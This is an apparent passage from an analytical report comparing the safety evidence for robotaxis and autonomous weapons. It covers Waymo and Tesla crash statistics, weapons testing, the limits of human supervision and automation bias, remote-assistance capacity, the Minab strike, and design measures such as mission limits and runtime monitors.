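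Waymo takes the human crash rates from police reports in the same counties. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

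The best outside check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report very minor incidents, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 75%. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

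The two analyses use different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Much of the gap probably arises because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to busy streets, whereas the IIHS figure is an average for the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do better than either benchmark, with 90% fewer injury crashes by the company's count and 76% fewer by the IIHS's. The IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco.

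Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often per mile than into the back of human drivers' cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. So even if Waymos often brake for obstacles that aren't there, as some suspect, this is very unlikely to be making rear-end crashes much more common overall. Such crashes do make up a large share of those Waymos still have.

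### What critics of the comparison say

Gizmodo objects that much of the data comes from Waymo and that its employees co-wrote much of the research. The IIHS study partly resolves this problem, but it also relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports from the companies. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee says there is no obvious information about these crashes that Waymo should release but hasn't. He would still like outsiders to do more of the analysis.

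About half the Waymos in the crashes the IIHS studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This inflates Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, but it can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, since Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

Another complaint is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, Koopman would prefer to compare the cars with a "careful and competent" driver. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study that instead compared Waymo with people driving recent models with modern safety features. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims.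 Compared with all drivers, it had 92% fewer, so the age of ordinary cars explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on ordinary city streets in mostly good weather. The evidence doesn't cover other companies or freeways, which both Waymo and the IIHS left out of their comparisons. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies. This method can show that a fleet has relatively few junction crashes, but not whether it crashes too often.

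### Why emergencies hardly show up

Crash figures leave out ambulances stuck behind a robotaxi. They do include crashes at emergency scenes, but these are too few to stand out in the total. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes such a scene. Waymo's cars would have driven about 27,000 of those miles, and human drivers would average 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous there, they would average one, out of roughly 180 injury crashes in the company's total.

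A useful measure would be failures per encounter with a fire engine, cordon or officer directing traffic. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If Waymo's cars really meet 50,000 emergency vehicles a week in California, they would reach that number in half a day. But someone has to judge each encounter and publish the result. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to require reports of blocked emergency crews, sudden stops and school-bus violations, along with every company's mileage (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

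### The dispute over Tesla's figures

Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the driver watches. In 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. Reuters examined the claim in a May 2026 investigation, which the insurance trade outlet Carrier Management (2026) republished.

Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but compared them with a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are milder. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the national figure, and the factor of ten fell to about three.

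Other problems kept him from concluding that FSD is three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, so the Teslas have more of the safety features that many carmakers now offer. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD gets into trouble and the driver takes over ten seconds before a crash, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. The senators' letter adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

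Tesla says the towing data best match what it calls major collisions, and concedes that its assumptions could raise or lower the national average. This does not explain why it did not use the airbag figures in the same federal data. By November 2025, Tesla had removed its older highway system, Autopilot, from the comparison and lowered its claim to seven times. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, reports that a year later the figure had risen to nine.

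Tesla makes a better argument in *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, which reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas that people drove with the other safety features on. The cars are alike and their sensors record crashes in the same way. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla admits it can't adjust for weather, traffic or time of day.

That choice could produce a large difference by itself. Suppose there is one crash per million easy miles and four per million hard miles, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 80% of the miles driven with FSD are easy, but only 40% of the miles people drive themselves are, FSD will have 1.6 crashes per million miles and the drivers 2.8. FSD would appear 43% safer without having prevented any crashes. Tesla compares crash rates on similar roads, which removes some of this bias, but not the bias from drivers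 taking over in heavy rain. The figures also describe a car with an attentive person in it, so they can't show how safe the car would be alone.

The dossier also reports that Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision caused by FSD. By the 3/n rule, this supports only a claim of fewer than 3.8 such collisions per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles, so 793,000 miles is too short a distance to show that FSD does better, even with no collisions.

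Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla presented its disputed figures to Swedish and Dutch officials. The Dutch vehicle authority also reviewed 1.8 million kilometres of data and made more than 1,000 test runs of its own, according to EVWire, and the system went on sale in the Netherlands in April 2026.

Critics' figures need the same care. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compares the crash rate of Tesla's small robotaxi fleet in Austin with the company's own estimate for human drivers. Part of the gap may come from reporting, because robotaxi companies report minor bumps that most people never would. Tesla could settle much of this by publishing its data, but it redacts its crash details in NHTSA's records. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal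 crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deaths listed in those records, about which the public can learn little.

### How militaries test

Armies test weapons in simulation, on ranges and in field exercises. In simulation, engineers can feed artificial scenes to the weapon's real computer. An aircraft can then carry a missile's seeker over a range many times without using up the missile. Live shots are the scarcest evidence because each one destroys a weapon and often a target. Even 20 hits in 20 shots show only that the failure rate is below about 14%, at 95% confidence.

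The United States separates developmental tests, in which engineers check a weapon against its specification, from operational tests, in which ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. Directive 3000.09 also calls for new tests after software changes. Legal reviews of new weapons draw on the results.

Some of the most useful findings have come from embarrassing failures. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force program that had learned to spot a missile from one angle. When testers gave it images from another sensor at a steeper angle, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, though its confidence scores suggested 90%. In July 2025, during a US Navy trial off California, a drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters. The Navy learned more from this than it would have from an uneventful trial, because the collision required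 two boats and a fault in one of them.

Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges for AI weapons and agree on common test methods. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying that some of its work was redundant. The remaining staff will have less time to question a programme's own results, which learned software is making harder to interpret, though the tests will not necessarily get worse.

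### Why weapons have no public error rate

Judging Waymo's crash rate requires counts of crashes and miles driven, and a comparable rate for human drivers. Equivalent figures are missing for autonomous weapons. Someone would have to investigate each strike, often in enemy-held territory, to learn who was hit. Armies don't publish how many autonomous attacks they launch, let alone how many people the software examined and did not target. There is also no agreed error rate for soldiers doing the same job.

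Police, insurers and injured people all have reasons to record a road crash, which improves the statistics. In a war, the army that fired may be the only party with the data, and it has reasons to keep them secret.

The hit rates from Ukraine don't fill the gap, because a drone that accurately hits the wrong truck counts as a success.

### Could machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that robots could behave more ethically in combat than human soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can wait for better evidence before firing. It feels no anger or fear, and it can combine data from more sensors than a person can. A 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq gives the argument some support. Fewer than half said that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted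 to mistreating them.

Machines also avoid some mistakes that tired or confused people make. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Its crew had the coordinates of a different building. According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft's targeting system at one point lined up correctly with that building, but the crew kept to the one they thought matched the description. Software that simply followed the coordinates would not have attacked the hospital.

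Following coordinates is much easier than telling a fighter from a frightened civilian, though. No published trial seems to have compared soldiers and an autonomous weapon on that task in the same scenes. Researchers could show both the same recorded approaches to a village, with armed men, farmers and people trying to surrender, and count wrong attacks as well as missed fighters. For a fair comparison, the soldiers would have to be under realistic stress and fatigue, since they would otherwise have an advantage over the machine. An opposing team would also have to design disguises, because leaving them out would favour the machine.

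Waymo's record makes Arkin's claim more plausible because it shows that a machine can outperform the average human at a dangerous task. But drivers mostly follow rules that make them predictable, and Waymo's cars can stop and request help. The record doesn't show how well software judges the intent of people who are hiding it.

A lower error rate wouldn't guarantee fewer deaths either. If a machine made half as many mistakes per strike but was cheap enough for an army to launch three times as many strikes, it would kill 50% more people by mistake.

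### What simulations, trials and field records can show

Simulation is best for finding failures. Engineers can replay a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes, or test events they could never stage safely. Waymo recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths, but the result depends on how well the engineers modelled everyone else's behaviour. A million simulated runs without a failure don't show that the failure rate on real roads is below three in a million, because the runs are not a random sample of real driving.

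Closed trials add real sensors, weather and radio interference. They can support a narrow claim, for example that a drone follows the wrong vehicle in fewer than 1% of daylight passes over a particular range. Repeating the same course provides less evidence than the same number of runs on varied courses. Tesla's dossier lists more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities without a dangerous failure, but many involved the same roundabouts and crossings.

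Hazards that nobody thought to test appear only in the field record, and only if someone counts both the failures and the opportunities to fail. The public bears the risk while that record builds up. Robotaxi companies can limit the risk by starting with a few cars on easy streets, and regulators can check the results before the fleet grows. An army can also start small, but it may never find out whom its weapon killed, so it has to rely more on testing beforehand. Testers could cover most of what a weapon will meet if it attacks only warships in a closed stretch of sea, but not if it looks for fighters in a town.

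## Can people supervise machines that act fast or out of contact?

Armies and robotaxi companies both rely on people to catch the errors that tests miss. A supervisor must know what the machine is doing and what is around it, and understand the machine well enough to recognise a mistake. The supervisor also needs time to act, the authority to overrule the machine and a working link to it. Lacking any one of these can make the rest useless. The safety driver in the self-driving Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg had a brake pedal and the authority to use it, but was looking at a phone.

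| What the supervisor needs | Jammed drone | Drone swarm | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | None once the link fails | More video than one person can watch | Usually good for one car, poor for the whole street |
| Time | None after launch or lock-on | Seconds, shared among many drones | Enough, until many cars ask at once |
| Understanding | Only what the operator knew beforehand | Poor, because the drones react to one another | Fair, though the scene may be confusing on screen |
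| Authority | Exists, but the operator can't use it | A stop order may reach only some drones | Limited, because a car can reject advice |
| Working link | Fails | Every drone needs one | Depends on mobile networks |

Jamming matters more the earlier in a flight it starts. If a portable jammer reaches 300 metres and a drone with terminal guidance flies at 20 metres a second, the drone is out of contact for 15 seconds. Someone could run 50 metres into its path in that time, but the operator saw the target just before losing contact. A drone that searches for its own targets may be out of contact for the whole flight, so the last human decision about it could be an hour old.

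A person supervising a swarm can run out of time even when the communications link works perfectly. If 30 drones each find a possible target within the same minute, and a careful look at each target takes ten seconds, one person needs five minutes to check them all. The army can assign five people, make the drones wait, or accept a two-second glance at each target.

A single robotaxi is much easier to supervise because it can usually stop and wait for an answer. Supervision becomes difficult when hundreds of them are waiting for answers from the same few people.

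### Taking back control

Researchers know most about drivers, because carmakers want to sell systems that drive until they reach their limits and then hand control back. The driver then has to put down the phone or book, look at the road, work out what is wrong and choose a response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%.

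One analysis in the review combined 520 cases from earlier research in which drivers took over from an automated car. Average takeover times in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds. Much of the variation comes from differences in the driving situation. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

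Drivers took over faster in real cars. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, company averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. But these were probably test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, so their times may be a poor guide to how quickly an owner who has been watching a film would take over.

Most drivers respond fairly quickly to a request to take over, but a minority take much longer, so a car that gives everyone the average time will leave many drivers without enough. More warning helps only up to a point, because drivers who get the request too early may see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need in a given situation and add a margin, though they say the idea needs more research.

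A driver can take over quickly from an automated system and still do it badly. Earlier experiments, cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), found that takeover quality also depends on how busy the driver's mind and eyes are and how well the driver understands the situation. The 2026 study examines real driving with Level 2 systems, where drivers often step in without any request from the car, so it measures the driver's first action relative to the moment the system switched off.

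Most takeover experiments measure how people respond to an alarm. A weapon that wrongly classifies a bus as an army truck with high confidence doesn't raise one, so its supervisor has to notice the error before they can respond.

### Watching for rare errors

People are bad at watching a screen for rare events over long periods. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals by having people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After 75 years, this decline is still one of the most robust findings in attention research, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, a paper on detecting controllers'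 fatigue.

*Underload on the Road*, which applies vigilance research to partly automated driving, says that people's performance at monitoring falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a study in which people detected 15% fewer targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Performance is more likely to decline when the task demands little and the events people are watching for are rare.

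Making a machine more reliable makes it harder to supervise. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* explains that operators tend to underestimate the chance of a failure when their systems fail once in 10 million hours. That is more than 1,100 years of continuous operation, so an operator could work a whole career without seeing a failure.

The laboratory results may not carry over exactly to real work. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* points out that much of the research uses simple, tightly controlled tasks. A drone operator who also has to navigate and talk on the radio may be less bored, but has less attention to spare for the screen. Some employers limit how long people monitor a screen without a break. European airport rules, for example, limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images at a time.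 An army with enough drone operators could rotate them in the same way, but a driver alone in a car has nobody to take over.

These findings weigh most heavily against keeping a human "on the loop", with only a veto. That person must do nothing for long stretches, then notice an error without being prompted and act within seconds. A person "in the loop" at least has to look at each case, but may simply accept the machine's answer.

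### Trusting the machine too much or too little

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shapes of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft that were partly hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

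Participants gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation.

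People with a moderate amount of experience with AI were the most likely to switch when the advice came from AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured experience with an index that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while people who know more learn its limits.

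The study is large and the advice was random, so it is good evidence that background affects how much people rely on AI, but weaker evidence that experienced people rely on it correctly. Switching answers is a mistake only if the advice was wrong, and these percentages combine good and bad advice. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. It may matter more in combat that people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they were least able to check the advice.

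Soldiers might behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

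Those percentages understate the problem because they also count trials in which the AI was right. After adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The cadets did so even though they had what they needed to reject it.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures look inflated. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with advice. The paper's count is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

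Encouragingly, cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). This made hardly any difference to the civilians. Training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the study can't prove it, because fewer than half of the invited cadets took part and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. Nobody in the study was tired or in danger. The experiment also couldn't measure whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is the mistake a supervisor with a veto is most likely to make.

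People can also die when operators distrust a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot crews in Iraq made the opposite mistake. Telling operators to be more sceptical would have helped the Patriot crews but not the crew of the *Vincennes*, so training has to teach operators when a particular system tends to be wrong.

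Comparable experiments with fire crews and emergency dispatchers are hard to find, although they have to judge machines' advice under similar pressure.

### When every machine asks at once

Remote assistance avoids some of these problems because the car sends a specific request and normally waits for the answer. Its weakness is that requests can arrive faster than assistants can answer them. At a hypothetical company, ten assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can together handle 20 a minute. If the company's cars send 30 requests a minute during a blackout, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

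If requests fall to 10 a minute after the surge, the assistants need another half-hour to clear the queue. Confusing scenes also take longer to judge. If each request took 45 seconds, the team would clear only about 13 a minute, and a new caller half an hour into the surge would wait more than 37 minutes.

Delays begin before demand exceeds capacity because requests come in bunches. If they arrive at random and vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 4 seconds at 15 requests a minute and about 50 seconds at 19. A company whose system works smoothly on a normal day may therefore have little spare capacity to handle a surge in demand.

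Stopped cars can also create more requests by blocking other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, describes noticing this in images of the San Francisco blackout. He has seen inadequate systems in the industry for sorting and assigning requests, and suggests that these can produce "spiraling delays". Assistants may have to free one particular car before the others in a jam can move. Answering requests in the order they arrive won't prioritize that car, or one stopped outside a fire station.

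Smith also speculates that the assistants did respond but the cars rejected all their suggestions. If so, more staff would not have helped.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published its findings the next month in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff have to help the cars.

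To judge whether a company has enough staff, outsiders would need to know how often its cars ask for help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo told Markey about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, as in the invented example, the assistants would fall behind once the average car asked for help more than once every 21 minutes. Nobody outside the company knows how close it comes to that rate on a normal day or in a blackout.

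About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in the Philippines. A specially trained team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. No other company in the inquiry uses overseas staff. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines must have a local driving licence but don't need an American one. Markey's office considers this a serious risk because traffic rules differ between the two countries.

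All the companies except Aurora and Tesla also reported how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant. Averages ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 for its American staff and 250 for those in the Philippines, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. According to the report, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

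For most companies, these delays probably matter less than the report implies. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference when the car is stationary and its remote assistant takes several seconds to understand the scene. Delay matters more for Tesla, whose staff can drive its cars remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to hit someone standing close by.

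The assistant who made the best-known mistake, giving a Waymo in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus, was in Michigan, so distance doesn't explain that error either. Markey's office uses the case to challenge the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo had told the senator that its system can reject suggestions, and Zoox that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". The objection is sound, because a car that requests help when its system can't resolve a question is poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

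In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. Publishing how often vehicles request help and how long they wait for it, including on the worst day of the year, would show whether the backup works when a city most needs it.

### A comparison from Minab

People may also lack the time to supervise software that only advises them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and suggests targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

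Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and staff cuts contributed to the strike on an Iranian school, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed analysts who had failed to notice the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed.

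These accounts are compatible. People may have put the school on the target list, and a faster process may have left less time to find the mistake. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, outsiders can't tell how much the speed contributed.

### What counts as human control?

Some people think a person should approve every strike, because someone who looks at the target just before the attack may notice what the software has missed. Requiring approval also gives one identifiable person a real decision to make. The military objection is that an army with this rule has to cancel attacks when its drones are jammed, while an enemy without it would go ahead with its own.

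Ukraine's experience suggests that requiring human approval reduces effectiveness less than this implies. Most of the reported improvement in hit rates comes from terminal guidance, which leaves the choice of target to a pilot. Requiring approval still reduces effectiveness substantially when jamming starts before the pilot can see a target, or when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to judge each one.

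Others argue that people can control a weapon before launch by limiting what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt has argued that whoever deploys such a weapon remains responsible for the precautions taken beforehand and for what follows. These limits still apply when communications are jammed, and they don't depend on anyone staying alert.

Setting limits in advance works better when the limits are tight and little changes inside them. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack any vehicle on a stretch of road where civilian cars pass at random, once every 20 minutes on average. The chance that no civilian car appears is 78% during a five-minute search but only 5% during an hour. A five-minute limit would therefore greatly reduce the danger, but a 22% chance of meeting a civilian car would still be far too high. At sea, a commander may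 be able to keep civilian ships out of the area altogether. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a narrow target, a single petrol station, but still killed three people nearby, because limiting the target does not protect people close to it.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls control over jammed drones "an illusion" because nobody can verify what they saw or attacked, even afterwards. He is right that this makes limits on such drones hard to check, but a drone that can't leave an empty minefield is under more human control than one searching a town, even if both are out of contact. Commanders have the least control when they know too little about the area to predict whom the drone will meet.

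Even when the link works perfectly, an operator may also approve a target without really checking it, because the machine is usually right or the next target is already waiting. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven before 2026 matched the targeting performance of a cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That leaves far fewer people to look at the evidence. On the first day in Iran, targets came up at a pace of one every 86 seconds. A single reviewer would have only that long for each target, while fifty sharing the work could spend more than an hour.

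Outsiders can't easily tell whether approvals are genuine. Early reports about Lavender, a system Israel used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza, said that officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision was the earlier choice of that threshold, and spending longer on each name would not have changed it.

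A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are checking carefully. If the software is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer and a careless one will both approve nearly everything. To tell them apart, airport scanners sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, and the screener's employer records whether the screener notices. Armies could add recorded scenes in which the software is known to have picked the wrong target to operators' training and exercises, run them at the speed they expect in war, and count how many of those targets people approve. Robotaxi companies could test their remote assistants the same way, using scenes with school buses.

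## Which designs limit the harm when a machine is wrong?

Testers and supervisors will miss some errors, but engineers can reduce the harm those errors cause. The simplest way is to decide in advance where a machine may act, for how long, against what, how many times, and with how much speed and force.

### Limits set beforehand

Imagine a drone that carries several small bombs and searches for enemy trucks in an area where it meets 40 civilian vehicles an hour. If it mistakes 1% of them for targets, a four-hour mission leads to 1.6 wrong attacks on average. A one-hour mission over half the area takes it past only 20 civilian vehicles, which lowers the average to 0.2. If its recognition software fails completely, though, it could keep attacking those vehicles until it runs out of bombs. Limiting the drone to one attack per mission would allow at most one wrong attack, however badly the software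 performs.

If enemy trucks are spread evenly over the area and the day, the machine also finds only an eighth as many of them on the shorter mission. Limits on area and time therefore reduce correct and mistaken attacks in the same proportion, unless the commander picks a place or an hour with few civilians.

Restricting the types of target a weapon may attack can limit the harm from its errors. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, suggests excluding human targets. It treats purely military, uncrewed objects, such as missiles and drones, as a possible exception to its strictest ethical objections. But a weapon that may attack only missiles can still mistake an aircraft for one, as Patriot batteries did in Iraq.

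The Pentagon's weapons directive originally limited only how long an autonomous weapon could take to complete an attack. The 2023 version added a limit on area, and Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS (2023), concluded that the US military cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". The directive gives no maximum, however. According to the US Department of Defense, the limits must match what the commander and operator intend, so a careless commander can set loose ones. (The ICRC wants a treaty to impose limits of this kind.)

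Civilian engineers more often limit speed and force. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², so a 50-kilogram delivery robot has 100 joules at 2 metres a second and 25 joules at 1 metre a second. Halving its speed makes a collision much milder even if the robot never detects the person it hits, but each delivery takes twice as long.

A timer or a count of remaining bombs depends less on sensors than a map boundary does, so it still works in fog and under jamming. A map boundary works only while the machine can determine its position. A drone's position error grows once it loses satellite navigation, so its designers should either draw the boundary well inside the permitted area or have the drone end the mission when its position becomes too uncertain.

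No published combat results seem to compare weapons with tight limits to weapons with loose ones. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 shows one advantage of tight limits. The company ended its freeway incidents at once, without first having to diagnose their cause, but it also ended its freeway service.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks a machine's actions while the machine is running and can override them. The monitors with the best field records check the actions of human drivers and pilots. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as similar cars without them. American F-16 fighters have a system that compares the jet's path with a stored terrain map and pulls up at the last moment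 if the pilot doesn't. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014.

A monitor can help only if it is switched on. Uber's self-driving test car was a converted Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled in self-driving mode so that the braking and self-driving systems would not interfere with each other. After the car killed Elaine Herzberg, Volvo simulated the crash with its braking active. According to federal investigators, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the rest.

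Many robot monitors use a control barrier function. This is a formula h(x) that is positive when the machine's state x is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −a·h(x),

where a is a positive constant that the engineers choose. In words, the safety margin may shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it.

For example, a robot is 5 metres from a person and must stay at least 1 metre away, so its margin h is 4 metres. With a = 0.5 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 metres a second, which limits how fast the robot may approach. The limit falls to 1 metre a second at a distance of 3 metres, 0.25 at 1.5 metres, and zero at 1 metre. If the planner commands 3 metres a second when the robot is 5 metres away, the monitor substitutes 2, the nearest permitted speed. Because the monitor leaves safe commands unchanged,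 engineers can add it to a learned controller without retraining.

A larger *a* lets the robot work faster but requires harder braking. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at *a* times its current speed, or 1 metre per second squared at the start of this example. With *a* = 1, it could approach at 4 metres per second but would then have to brake at 4 metres per second squared. If its brakes are too weak for that, it will reach a state in which no available command satisfies the rule.

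The robot's safe speed also depends on how the person is moving. If the person walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 metres a second when they are 5 metres apart, and it must back away at 3 metres. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026), a filter that ignored the speed of obstacles led to more collisions in simulation than one that allowed for it. The filter that ignored speed also became unsafe in a tank test with an underwater robot and an oncoming obstacle.

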